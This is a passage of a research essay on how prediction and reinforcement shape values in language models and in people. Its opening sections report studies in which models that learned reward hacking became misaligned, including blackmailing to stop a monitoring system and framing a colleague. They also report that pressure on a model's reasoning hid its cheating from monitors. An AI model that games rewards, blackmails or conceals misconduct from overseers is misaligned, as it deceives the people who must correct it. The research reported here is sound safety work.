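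The researchers then tested the models in conversations with an automated auditor and in two scenarios. In one, a model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a monitoring system, and in the other, it could frame a colleague for breaking the law. Models that had learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined scale of misalignment. But when the researchers stated in the training prompt that cheating counted as aligned behaviour in this case, the scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. This technique, called inoculation prompting, didn't stop the cheating.

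The selection argument is one explanation. Suppose a malicious character would cheat 90% of the time and a well-meaning one 10%, and that attempts are independent. Each instance of cheating that training reinforces then multiplies the odds of the malicious character over the well-meaning one by nine, so four instances raise them from 1 in 1,000 to about 6.6 to 1. If the prompt permits cheating, both characters might cheat 90% of the time, and reinforcing it wouldn't change the odds. The same scores are therefore different evidence about character in the two cases.

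Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the permission before reinforcement, by training the model to predict about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as a way for developers to find weaknesses in their tests. The model then described cheating favourably, even under adversarial questioning. After reinforcement, however, its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than without the documents. The documents had raised misalignment somewhat before reinforcement, mainly in the blackmail scenario, but the final difference remained when the researchers left that scenario out. The model's statements about cheating therefore poorly predicted how learning to cheat would change it.

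Models trained on documents that linked cheating to particular ethical stances showed those stances once they learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that training on such documents can add a new association more reliably than it can override an existing one. This supports the view that pretraining sets defaults that later training has to work against.

The basic effect is less reliable than these results suggest. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* found consistent cheating in several open models, but severe misalignment on only some tests. When training included a penalty for moving away from the starting model, a model learned to cheat while describing a real attempt at the problem in its written reasoning. Jose and Stastny also mention that inoculation prompting had no measurable benefit in experiments by Golechha and colleagues.

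Rewarding good conduct can have broad effects too. Jagadeesh's team at OpenAI trained two models with the same amount of reinforcement. For one, they replaced 5% of the usual training data with realistic conversations in which they rewarded traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. That model did better on 44 of 53 alignment tests outside its training data, and its average across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It was statistically significantly better on 30 tests and significantly worse on three.

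In a stricter version, all the replacement conversations were about health. The model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, and its score for avoiding cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. The rise in that score looks more like a change in disposition than in skill, because an honest model and a cheating one can both recognise an impossible task.

Training can also change what a model writes about its conduct without improving the conduct. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, separate from any production model, to estimate what happens when training puts direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while cheating-related terms in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share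 of cheating that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs in the solutions track the amount of cheating, there were about 126 cases by the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. Someone who judged the model by its reasoning would have seen an improvement while its conduct got worse. In a comparable run, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant once the reasoning was no longer visible. Google takes this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the fall in mentions.

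### Small updates and large datasets

Fine-tuning a model on harmful advice about a narrow subject, such as medicine, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. This effect, called emergent misalignment, doesn't need reinforcement or a large change to the weights. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it by supervised fine-tuning with a single rank-one LoRA update. The 13-number update described earlier improved a model's mathematics, so an update's small size or low rank doesn't show whether it changed an ability or a value.

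Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that the amount of data matters because a model tends to return to the behaviour it learned from its largest dataset. They treat the model as a program that compresses a large pretraining dataset, a small alignment dataset, and a still smaller dataset that disturbs the result. In their derivation, the disturbance changes the model's fit to each dataset at a rate inversely proportional to the dataset's size. With 10¹³ pretraining tokens and 10⁹ alignment tokens, the fit to the alignment data would deteriorate about 10,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the softer spring further.

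In their experiments, further fine-tuning undid alignment quickly at first, then more slowly as models approached their pretrained behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining data.

The derivation assumes that the model compresses all the datasets together, so the order of training makes no difference. But order did matter in the experiments by Tice and colleagues, where adding synthetic documents only near the end changed the base models more than adding ten times as many throughout pretraining. Equal amounts of data can also produce values that differ in how well they last. After fine-tuning on inaccurate or unsafe medical answers, OpenAI's model with the 5% of special conversations kept better alignment scores than the comparison model, although both had received the same amount of reinforcement.

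### Which measures predicted the results

Each measure would help us study values if it let us predict which change to training would most affect a model's choices.

| Measure | Relevant result | Did it predict the effect on values? |
|---|---|---|
| Compute share | Replacing 5% of the reinforcement data improved 44 of 53 tests at equal compute (Jagadeesh and colleagues) | No |
| Data volume | After post-training, misaligned choices were 13.2% with synthetic documents throughout pretraining and 15.2% with a tenth as many at the end (Tice and colleagues) | No, though it may help predict how easily alignment comes undone |
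| Information content | A statement in the prompt prevented most of the misalignment without changing what earned a reward (Jose and Stastny) | The total didn't; information about the value did better |
| Weight update | A rank-one change made a model broadly harmful (Turner, Soligo and colleagues) | No |
| Behavioural attribution | Fine-tuning mattered most in small open models and in Gemini, but not in OLMo 2 32B | Often, within similar training recipes |

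Information content is a better measure if we count only the bits about the value in question. Ordinary preference pairs contained little information about political stance, and training on them usually changed the model's stance little. DPO changed it a great deal when the pairs differed in stance. PPO with the same labels left the model's opinions unchanged, so this count is an upper limit on what a model could learn, as it is for abilities.

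How much a score reveals about a model's character is also hard to calculate before training, because it depends on which behaviours the model associates with which characters. Researchers can't learn those associations simply by asking the model. Jose and Stastny's model gave favourable answers about cheating and still became more misaligned when it learned to cheat.

Output distance predicted forgetting better than weight distance did. It may also be useful for studying a model's values, because Bhatia's team changed a model's opinions more when they relaxed PPO's penalty on output distance. But output distance alone doesn't show whether a change is for better or worse.

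Behavioural attribution directly measures an effect on a model's choices in one experiment, so its value as a prediction depends on whether the result carries over to another model. The evidence from Gemini suggests that results sometimes carry over despite a large difference in scale, but training for both Gemini and the small models relied heavily on supervised fine-tuning. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison for a model with much longer reinforcement on open-ended tasks, using choices that resemble the ones it will face in use.

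## Applying the measures to a human lifetime

People learn from both prediction and reinforcement, so the same five measures apply to them in principle, but a person is much harder to measure than a model. Developers can log every update to a model and save every version of it. A brain does both kinds of learning at once, and there is no record of which kind caused which change.

### Prediction and reward in the brain

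Many neuroscientists think the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, learns by predicting its inputs. In this view, when signals from the eyes or ears differ from the prediction, the difference changes the synapses, the connections between neurons. The evidence for this view is less direct than the evidence about learning from reward.

Much of the evidence about reward comes from midbrain neurons that release dopamine. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague matched recordings of these neurons in monkeys to a theory from computer science. The neurons fired in a burst when a monkey received juice it didn't expect. Once a cue reliably came before the juice, the burst came at the cue instead of at the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, the neurons fired less when it was due.

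The theory explains all three results with a quantity called the reward prediction error:

δ = r + γV′ − V

Here r is the reward just received, V is the future reward the animal expected a moment ago, V′ is what it expects now, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. If a monkey expected 0.6 units of reward, gets 1 and expects nothing further, the error is 0.4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the expectation rises to 0.64. *The Dopamine Prediction Error*, a review of this research, stresses that the error can raise or lower the value of the preceding cue, depending on whether the outcome was better or worse than expected.

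Despite its name, a reward prediction error counts as reinforcement in the sense used here, because the animal predicts a score and the error makes its recent behaviour more or less likely. The expected reward is subtracted from the actual reward, just as GRPO subtracts the group average from each score.

In 1999 Kenji Doya proposed that three parts of the brain learn in different ways. In his account, the cortex learns the structure of its inputs without a teacher. The basal ganglia, which receive much of the brain's dopamine, learn from reward. The cerebellum learns from errors, such as the difference between an intended and an actual movement. Its learning fits best under prediction, though the errors can also concern what the animal was trying to do.

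### Dopamine signals that aren't about reward

Dopamine also seems to take part in predictive learning. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded dopamine release in rats that first learned which neutral cues went together and only later learned about reward. Dopamine release tracked errors in predicting the neutral cues even before reward was introduced. Diederen and Fletcher (2020), in *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond*, review theories in which dopamine signals the size of an error regardless of whether the outcome was better or worse than expected. Such a signal could help an animal learn how the world works, but the animal couldn't learn from it alone which actions to repeat.

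A third kind of dopamine signal concerns the animal's own actions. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) found that one part of the basal ganglia in mice receives a signal of how unexpected an action was. This signal strengthens the link between a sound and the action that followed, whether or not the action was rewarded. This resembles training a model to predict its own rollouts without their scores. Because earlier rewards influenced which actions the mouse now repeats, this learning belongs in the mixed column, along with the copy that Sheng and colleagues trained on saved rollouts.

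Another finding suggests that how much an animal learns from each reward depends on the time between rewards. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, taught thirsty mice that a short tone came before a drop of sugar water. One group got a drop about every minute and the other about every ten minutes. The first group needed 94 trials to learn and the second only 8.8, so both took about an hour and a half of training. The first group's extra rewards did not make it learn any sooner.

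The researchers then ruled out several simpler explanations. Mice that got only six trials a day, a minute apart, learned as slowly per trial as the first group, so the second group's advantage didn't come from fewer rewards per day. The rule also held when the researchers replaced the sugar water with mild shocks. But it failed when rewards came an hour apart, and mice needed 3.6 trials instead of the predicted 1.3.

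Burke and colleagues explain the rule with a model that estimates how often the cue came before a reward, updating the estimate at each reward. To turn this into a forecast, the model also needs an estimate of how common the cue and the reward are overall. Both estimates should cover the same stretch of past time, so when rewards are rare, each reward has to change the first estimate more. The standard models based on reward prediction errors didn't reproduce the rule with any of the settings the researchers tried.

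### Shares of neurons and energy

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Roughly 80% are in the cerebellum and just under 20% in the cortex, which leaves less than 1% for everything else, including the basal ganglia. Anatomical estimates suggest that people have about half a million dopamine neurons, or 0.0006% of the total. By this count, reinforcement would account for a very small share of the brain's neurons.

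Dopamine neurons don't store most of what reinforcement teaches. Each one branches widely and can influence hundreds of thousands of synapses in the basal ganglia, many of which carry signals from the cortex. In slices of mouse brain, dopamine strengthened such a synapse only if it arrived within about two seconds after the synapse had been active. Cortical signals, which depend on what the cortex has learned by prediction, therefore determine which synapses dopamine can change. Dopamine also reaches the cortex. For these reasons, we can't sort synapses into predictive and reinforced ones and count each group.

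Measuring energy has the same problem, because we could estimate how much each brain region uses but not how much goes to each kind of learning. We also can't separate the energy a brain uses for learning from the energy it uses for acting. A developer can record how much electricity a model used in training and how much it used in answering questions, but a brain runs on about 20 watts whether a child is learning to grasp a cup or just drinking from it, and the same activity in the same cells serves both purposes.

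### What a four-year-old has seen

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun estimates that a child receives about 10¹⁵ bytes of visual data by the age of four. He multiplies 16,000 waking hours (5.8 × 10⁷ seconds) by a flow of about 20 megabytes per second through the optic nerves. A language model trained on 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each receives 2 × 10¹³ bytes, about a fiftieth as much. LeCun concludes that people learn most of what they know by observing and acting in the world.

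The figure of 20 megabytes per second assumes two eyes, a million nerve fibres per eye and 10 bytes per second in each fibre (Le 2025, *Model Distillation*). This rate is close to a maximum. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, calculate that an optic nerve could carry about 100 million bits per second if strong stimuli kept every fibre firing 50 times a second. Two nerves would then carry about 25 megabytes per second, and ordinary viewing should produce less.

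*The restless brain* gives much lower rates, with about a million bits per second leaving the retina and only 10,000 reaching the input layer of the visual cortex. The table applies each rate to the same 16,000 hours.

| Estimate | Bits per second | Total by age four | Compared with 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optic nerves, LeCun | 160 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes | 58 times as much |
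| Leaving the retina, *The restless brain* | 1 million | 7.2 × 10¹² bytes | About a third |
| Input layer of the visual cortex, *The restless brain* | 10,000 | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ bytes | About 1/280 |

Whether a child has seen more data than a language model therefore depends on the estimate and on where along the visual pathway we measure. It also depends on the amount of training text, which has grown. DeepSeek-V4's 33 trillion tokens take up about 6.6 × 10¹³ bytes at LeCun's two bytes each, which lowers his ratio of visual data to text from 58 to 17. Much of the visual data is also redundant, because consecutive moments of vision are nearly identical. LeCun regards this redundancy as an advantage, because a predictive system learns from regularities.

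Rewarding events are harder to count, because it isn't clear what should qualify. A child who gets ten obvious rewards a day, such as meals and hugs, has had about 15,000 by the age of four. Counting one per waking minute gives 960,000. Dopamine neurons also respond to cues that only change what an animal can expect, so we might count every waking second, which gives 58 million. The highest count is about 4,000 times the lowest.

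If people learn as Burke's mice did, the choice among these counts may matter less than it seems. A child who gets ten times as many rewards of one kind in the same period might learn no more about what predicts them. But the mice learned one simple association, with rewards between 30 seconds and ten minutes apart, so applying the result to people is a large extrapolation.

### Ten bits or millions of bits per second

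In *What kind of a graphical model is the brain?* (2005), the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton used numbers like these to ask whether people owe their perceptual abilities mainly to evolution or to what they see in their own lifetimes. He estimated that human perception uses about 10¹³ synapses and that a person has a few hundred million seconds of visual experience. With 3 × 10⁸ seconds, a person would have to set about 33,000 synapses per second. He suspected that people are born with a learning method that uses a detailed error signal with many components, which would supply millions of bits per second. Hinton didn't discuss rewards within a lifetime, but by the same arithmetic an occasional pass/fail reward would supply far too little information, even if each synapse needed only one bit.

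Zheng and Meister get a very different number by measuring what people do. A fast typist makes ten keystrokes a second, and each letter carries only about one bit because English is predictable, so typing conveys about 10 bits per second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second. Most of the activities they reviewed fall between 5 and 50 bits per second. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) found an even lower limit, 3 to 4 bits per second, for the mental control that selects what to process (*The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*).

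A person learning 10 bits per second, day and night for 100 years, would take in about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or less than 4 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister describe this as learning at a card champion's pace, but that pace is 18 bits per second, which would give about 7 gigabytes. They estimate that the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses could hold about 5 bits each, or 5 × 10¹⁴ bits in total, so 4 gigabytes would fill less than 0.01% of that estimated capacity.

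The two views differ by a factor of at least 100,000, partly because they count different things. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the 10 bits cover only information that changes the outcome of a task, such as which key a person presses but not how hard. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the rate would be far higher if it included the unconscious signals that people use to stand and walk.

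How much predictive learning can contribute depends largely on whether information can change the brain without passing through this narrow channel. Zheng and Meister doubt that much does. They cite kittens raised among vertical stripes, which saw line orientations spanning about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180. Even if the kittens' brains adapted perfectly, they learned only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. Other simple statistics of natural scenes also take few bits to describe, because they are much the same across the visual field.

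This argument seems too narrow to settle the matter. A child also learns what a dog looks like from behind and how milk spreads across a table, and neither follows from the distribution of line angles. Zheng and Meister write that nobody has proposed a convincing way around the limit. If predictive learning in the cortex works as its supporters think, it would be one, because its errors wouldn't have to reach awareness.

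### How much dopamine could carry

A pass/fail score gives a language model at most one bit per rollout, but dopamine responses vary in size. *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* describes an experiment with two gambles, one paying 0.5 or 0.8 ml of juice and the other 0.1 or 1.2 ml. Both average 0.65 ml. A learning model that used an animal's dopamine responses as its rewards gave the riskier gamble a higher value, and the animal's own choices showed the same preference. The responses therefore reflected how much the animal wanted each amount, not just whether it got a reward.

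The firing rate of dopamine neurons puts an upper limit on how much information they can carry. Zheng and Meister give about 2 bits per spike as typical of neurons in many species. If half a million dopamine neurons each fire five times a second, and each sends a different message, they could carry at most 5 million bits per second. If they all send the same message, the limit is 10 bits per second, which is still 6,000 bits over a ten-minute game.

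Even 6,000 bits probably far overestimates the new information. Spikes also carry signals about movement and neutral cues. When a dopamine neuron responds to a cue that predicts juice, its response mostly reflects what the animal had already learned. As with a value function in a language model, this provides a learning signal earlier but adds little to the information the eventual reward could provide.

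The table compares the two kinds of learning on three sets of assumptions. The last row allows one bit for one reward a minute.

| What we count | Prediction, bits per second | Reinforcement, bits per second | Reinforcement's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most the nerves could carry | 160 million | 5 million | 3% |
| Lower estimate for the retina, one shared dopamine signal | 1 million | 10 | 0.001% |
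| What people can use, pass/fail rewards | 10 | 0.017 | 0.2% |

Combining figures from different rows can put reinforcement's share almost anywhere between 0 and 100%. Using the optic nerves' 160 million bits for prediction and 0.017 bits for reinforcement gives 0.00000001%, while using 10 bits for prediction and dopamine's 5 million for reinforcement gives more than 99.99%. A human percentage is comparable with a model's only if both are based on the same kind of bit.

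### Changes at the synapses

Nobody has saved versions of a human brain from before and after a period of learning. Brain scans of living people can show changes in the size or activity of a region, but each point in the image averages over very many synapses. Researchers can measure single synapses in tissue from surgery or from people who have died, but only once, so they have no earlier measurement to subtract.

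Researchers can use microscopes to follow individual synapses in a living mouse for weeks, and can block or trigger dopamine while the mouse learns. These experiments can show that dopamine changed a particular set of synapses, but not how much it changed the whole brain, let alone how much it changes a human brain over a childhood.

A complete set of measurements would still be hard to interpret. If Zheng and Meister are right about how little people learn, the brain has over 10,000 times more storage than it needs, and there could be many ways to store the same lesson. A large change in the brain might then store only a few bits inefficiently, just as a language model can learn from an update that is specified by thirteen numbers but alters every entry in a matrix.

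### Lesions, drugs and deprivation

Behavioural attribution requires comparing two learners who differ in only one kind of learning. Nobody can raise a child without prediction or without reward, so researchers study the effects of brain damage, drugs and unusual upbringings instead. Each corresponds to a different experiment on a model.

| Evidence | Closest experiment on a model | Main difference |
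|---|---|---|
| Raising kittens among stripes | Changing the pretraining data | It may also disrupt normal growth |
| Loss of dopamine neurons in Parkinson's disease | Damaging a finished model | Decades of reinforcement have already happened |
| A drug that raises dopamine | Changing the size of reinforcement updates | The drug also affects movement and motivation |
| Changing the time between rewards | Changing the training schedule | The task is simple and the learners are mice |

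In *Effects of L-dopa during Auditory Instrumental Learning in Humans*, volunteers learned which tones signalled a chance to earn a reward. Some took L-dopa, which the body turns into dopamine, and the others took a placebo. The two groups learned at about the same rate. Both groups still had their own dopamine, so this doesn't show that people learn such things without it. Raising the overall level may also do little if learning depends on the timing of brief bursts.

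Removing dopamine altogether makes it hard to test what an animal has learned. Mice genetically engineered so that the relevant neurons can't make dopamine barely move, and they starve unless they receive L-dopa. If a mouse doesn't walk to the food, researchers can't tell whether it has learned where the food is. To separate learning from performance, they have to remove dopamine only during training and restore it for the test.

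Burke's study of mice comes closest to the controlled comparisons that researchers make with models. All the groups heard the same tone and got the same drops, while the researchers separately varied the spacing of the trials, their number and the other events between them. These experiments measure how a change in reward affects one habit, but they don't measure how much prediction and reinforcement each contribute to the abilities gained over a lifetime.

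### Does the genome count as earlier training?

A newborn's brain already has structure from natural selection, which looks a lot like reinforcement. Genes whose carriers leave more offspring than average become more common, much as a policy gradient makes above-average rollouts more likely. If evolution counts as training, reinforcement's share of a human's training could be much larger.

The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ bases of 2 bits each, so Zheng and Meister set an upper limit of 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 0.8 gigabytes, on what genes could contribute to the brain. They consider even this far too generous, because it assumes that every base affects the brain independently. The genome would supply about 17% of the combined total if lifetime learning contributes 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, and 0.0002% if learning contributes a million bits per second over the same 100 years.

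Hinton's argument favours a smaller share for evolution. He argues that fitness is a single number, which limits how much information evolution can use, and that a person can search more possibilities in one lifetime than evolution has in the whole history of the species. He bets that evolution's main contribution was the learning method.

A small number of genetic bits could still matter a lot, because genes also determine what counts as a reward. Sweetness and pain affect an infant before anyone teaches it to care about them. The genome therefore supplies part of what a developer provides for a model: the network design, the learning rule and the grader. Developers choose these partly by trial and error over many discarded models, and the earlier calculations for DeepSeek-R1-Zero did not count that search as training. Treating people the same way means leaving evolution out of the lifetime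 total and reporting the genome separately, as the starting point.

### Reward chooses what the child sees

A language model's predictions don't affect its pretraining text, but a child influences what it learns from by turning its head, crawling towards some things and ignoring others. Zheng and Meister estimate that the eyes take in about a billion bits per second and that behaviour uses about 10, so attention discards nearly everything. Whatever guides attention therefore has a large influence on what the child learns.

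Reward helps guide where a child looks. Suppose that smiles, food and comfort raise the share of waking time a child spends looking at people from 30% to 50%. Over 16,000 waking hours, this adds 3,200 hours of looking at people, or 2.3 × 10¹⁴ bytes at LeCun's rate, which is more than ten times the text in his comparison. The loss rule would class everything the cortex learned from those extra hours as prediction, even though the child would have spent them looking at something else without the rewards.

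Curiosity also guides attention, but it is harder to classify. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun describes it as choosing an action because its outcome is uncertain, then correcting the prediction if it was wrong. His example is eight-month-old infants in high chairs, who throw one toy after another to the floor and watch it fall. By ten months most have learned that objects fall, and a helium balloon fascinates them. If the brain treats a surprising result as a reward, the infant collects data through reinforcement and learns from it through prediction. But an infant could also choose the uncertain action by planning, without being rewarded for surprise.

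A 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein shows one way to separate choosing the data from learning from it. They put pairs of kittens in a small carousel. One kitten walked, and its movements carried the other around in a basket, so both saw nearly the same things. Only the walking kittens learned, as kittens normally do, to put out their paws as a surface approached and to avoid a steep drop. But Sheng's copy of a language model learned almost everything from rollouts that another model had written. The most likely reason for the difference is that the copy received the other model's actions as text, while the carried kitten saw the results of movements it hadn't made.

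## Whether human values come from prediction or from reward

We can ask which kind of learning makes a person care about one outcome more than another, even though we can't say what share of their learning comes from reward. Four accounts by researchers in AI safety and machine learning differ on this question. We can test them by looking at people whose culture, genes or rewards differ in some unusual way.

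### Four accounts

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, argues that reward creates human values and that the brain stores them in its concepts. A brain can't learn the expected reward of every situation separately, so it groups situations that lead to similar rewards under one concept. Sotala suggests that the good or bad feeling attached to a concept records this expected reward. These feelings spread the way a reinforcement learner passes expected reward back to earlier steps. For example, a person who avoids zoos for fear of snakes may become anxious about any occasion where someone could invite them to a zoo. Some concepts lose their appeal when the original reward stops, but others stay attractive for their own sake.

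In Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory, reward strengthens habits of thought that apply in particular contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The smile triggers a reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to tell a joke. After many such events, the person has a "shard", a learned influence that favours friendly plans when friends are around. In this theory, a person's values are a collection of shards.

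Pope told AXRP that people also have values in the sense that they tend to think of some plans and outcomes rather than others. A preference of this kind takes the form of a prediction. For example, if experimenters punish groups of beetles for breeding too fast, people tend to expect the beetles to nobly breed less, although evolutionary biology predicts something else. Similarly, someone planning to get a mother out of a burning building thinks of firefighters, not of an explosion that would also get her out.

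Beren Millidge gives prediction a larger role. In his view, people learn most of their values from their culture, as concepts in the brain's predictive model of the world, and these concepts are only loosely connected to innate drives such as hunger. A child who keeps hearing "generous" alongside "good" and "kind" can learn that people admire generosity before anyone has praised the child for it. Reward attaches good or bad feelings to some concepts, and the feelings then spread to related concepts. Millidge thinks this is why people who share one political opinion often share several others that don't logically follow from it.

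Steven Byrnes thinks people care about one another because of innate social drives. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he describes two kinds of learning that continue throughout life. Learning that the capital of Uganda is Kampala improves a person's predictions but leaves their desires unchanged, while trying a new activity and enjoying it creates a new desire.

Byrnes gives the most weight to two social rewards, which he describes in *Social drives 1* (2025). Sympathy Reward is pleasure at a friend's happiness and displeasure at a friend's suffering. Approval Reward comes from believing that people we like or admire think well of us. Thought alone can trigger either reward, as when a person realises that a confusing remark an hour ago was a compliment. Byrnes has proposed a brain circuit for these rewards, but he calls it a sketch in the subtitle of *Neuroscience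 of human social instincts* (2026).

All four accounts include both kinds of learning. An important disagreement is whether a value can outlast the reward that created it. Sotala thinks some values can, but Byrnes thinks the brain soon unlearns a desire that no longer predicts reward, so concern for others lasts only if it continues to be rewarded.

### Whether empathy needs its own reward

Millidge has argued that empathy arises without any special drive. The brain receives few rewards, so it has to estimate how rewarding a new situation will be from its resemblance to familiar ones. "I am in pain" and "you are in pain" are similar, so some of the bad feeling about the first should carry over to the second.

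Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that brains easily learn to treat similar things differently. Tofu and feta look alike, but liking one doesn't make someone who has tasted both like the other. People's brains should also learn quickly that a friend's meal doesn't fill their own stomachs. Suppose a child likes hugs and at first expects 0.6 units of reward from seeing someone else get one. If the actual reward is always zero and the learning rate is 0.1, the expectation falls to about 0.07 after the child sees 20 such hugs.

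Byrnes therefore thinks something must prevent the brain from correcting the spillover. He proposes that innate circuits detect faces, voices and touch, and that a second system learns which thoughts go with the presence of a person. This second system updates only when people are present, so thinking about an absent friend's trouble still produces a real negative reward, and the brain doesn't learn to stop caring while the friend is away.

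Byrnes illustrates this with a thought experiment in which an all-powerful being offers to buy his spouse a bubble tea if he lets it destroy a planet of happy aliens. Nobody would find out, but he would refuse because the thought of the aliens' suffering is itself unpleasant. A commenter guessed that at least 1 to 5% of people would keep accepting such offers. Byrnes agreed and said he only meant to show that this kind of concern is possible, not that everyone has it.

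Another commenter suggested that no special circuit is necessary if kindness is rewarded in nearly every environment a person encounters. Byrnes answered that people readily drop childhood habits when their circumstances change. As a child he learned that driving a car was forbidden and dangerous, but he started driving without hesitation once he was old enough. His example doesn't refute the suggestion, because driving became rewarding at that age while kindness had been rewarding all along. But the suggestion explains kindness towards people who can return it better than concern for strangers who can't.

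In a comment under *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Millidge argued that culture, including explicit reasoning, creates much of the morality that matters for AI. Until the 18th century, he wrote, almost nobody objected to slavery, not even people who saw slaves suffer every day. He considered utilitarian concern for all suffering deeply unnatural to human instincts, and thought some people now feel it strongly only because they have absorbed the idea. He would rather have a being with the morals of the AI model Claude Opus rule the world than a randomly chosen human.

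Byrnes agreed that people absorb culture, but he thinks they do so because they want to, particularly from people they admire, so the learning depends on reward rather than on prediction alone. He also thinks every successful moral movement appeals to some innate feeling, such as compassion, spite or a sense of justice. No movement campaigns for something that appeals to no such feeling, such as trees having an even number of leaves. When discussing the comparison with Claude, he wrote that he might have been thinking about part of the problem wrongly.

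The history of slavery is a rough natural experiment. People's genes changed very little between 1700 and 1900, so their innate drives must have been nearly the same, but their views on slavery changed a great deal. Innate drives may rule out caring about leaf counts, but culture still shapes much of what people value. This doesn't show that culture works through prediction, since abolitionists also changed which opinions earned respect, which is a kind of reward.

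### Six natural experiments

In the cases below, one influence on a person's values differs while others stay roughly the same.

| Case | Roughly constant | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | The genes a child shares with its birth parents | The family, and sometimes the country |
| Migration | The migrant's genes and earlier life | The surrounding culture |
| Twins | Age, parents and home | How many genes the two have in common |
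| Psychopathic traits | The norms a person hears and the laws that apply | The response to other people's distress |
| Drugs that imitate dopamine | The patient's upbringing and knowledge | Dopamine signalling |
| Congenital insensitivity to pain | Culture and most other rewards | Pain |

In a 2002 study, Abrahamson, Baker and Caspi compared adopted and non-adopted teenagers in the Colorado Adoption Project with their parents. They found a clear family influence on the teenagers' religious attitudes, but no genetic influence. They found that both family and genes influenced conservatism.

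This shows that upbringing matters, but a new family changes both what the child hears and learns to predict and what earns a smile or a scolding. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have transmitted norms since early in human history. Children can also learn much of what they need to know about norms without deliberate teaching, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*. Even the motivation to follow norms might come partly from culture. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes disputes the standard view that people inherit mental mechanisms specialised for norms and proposes a cultural explanation.

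Sotala mentions possible evidence that living in a culture between the ages of 9 and 15 permanently makes its norms feel obvious. In 2011 Cheung, Chudek and Heine found something similar among people who had moved from Hong Kong to Vancouver. Those who arrived young identified more with Canadian culture the longer they had lived there, but those who arrived later in life did not. A sensitive period like this suggests that values depend on more than current rewards, because older migrants also have to win the approval of their new neighbours. But the difference may instead arise because teenagers care more about what their peers think.

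Diplomats in New York provide a cleaner test. Until late 2002, diplomatic immunity let them ignore parking fines. Fisman and Miguel found that diplomats from more corrupt countries left more fines unpaid, although all of them parked in the same city and none faced a penalty. Then the city gained the power to take away their number plates, and unpaid violations fell by about 98%. The norms that diplomats brought with them influenced their behaviour when there was no penalty, but a penalty had a much larger effect. We can't be sure that prediction alone sustained the norms, since each diplomat also had colleagues from home whose opinion mattered.

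*Temperament and Character in the Child and Adolescent Twin Study in Sweden* measured cooperativeness, a personality trait that includes helpfulness and compassion. The correlation between twins was 0.59 for identical pairs, who share all their genes, and 0.40 for fraternal pairs, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If growing up together affects both kinds of twins equally, the difference of 0.19 is half of the genetic effect, so genes account for 38% of the variation. Subtracting 0.38 from 0.59 leaves 21% for the environment that twins share, such as their parents and home. The other 41% comes from separate experiences and measurement error.

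The estimate for shared environment is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 37%. It is also higher than usual. *Physical and Cultural Inheritance Enhance Agency* notes that shared environment normally has only a modest effect on traits in adulthood. In *The winding roads to adulthood*, a study of young adults, genes accounted for 53% of the variation in concern for the environment. Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016) examined DNA directly in *The genetics of neuroticism and human values* and found that a score built from many gene variants linked to neuroticism also predicted a pattern across people's values as a whole.

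These results count against the idea that people simply absorb the values around them. They don't show that the genes work through reward, because genes could also affect how fast a person learns or how others treat them. Twin studies also estimate only how much genes contribute to differences between people. Genes give people five fingers on each hand, but most differences in the number of fingers adults have are due to accidents. In the same way, a sympathy drive that was equally strong in everyone would contribute nothing to these percentages, even if nobody could care about others without it.

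Some people with strong psychopathic traits know the norms of their society and break them without remorse. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser reported in 2010 that offenders with psychopathy judged moral dilemmas much as other people did. Their knowledge of norms isn't always intact, though. In earlier experiments by James Blair, offenders with psychopathy were worse at distinguishing moral rules, such as the rule against hurting people, from conventions.

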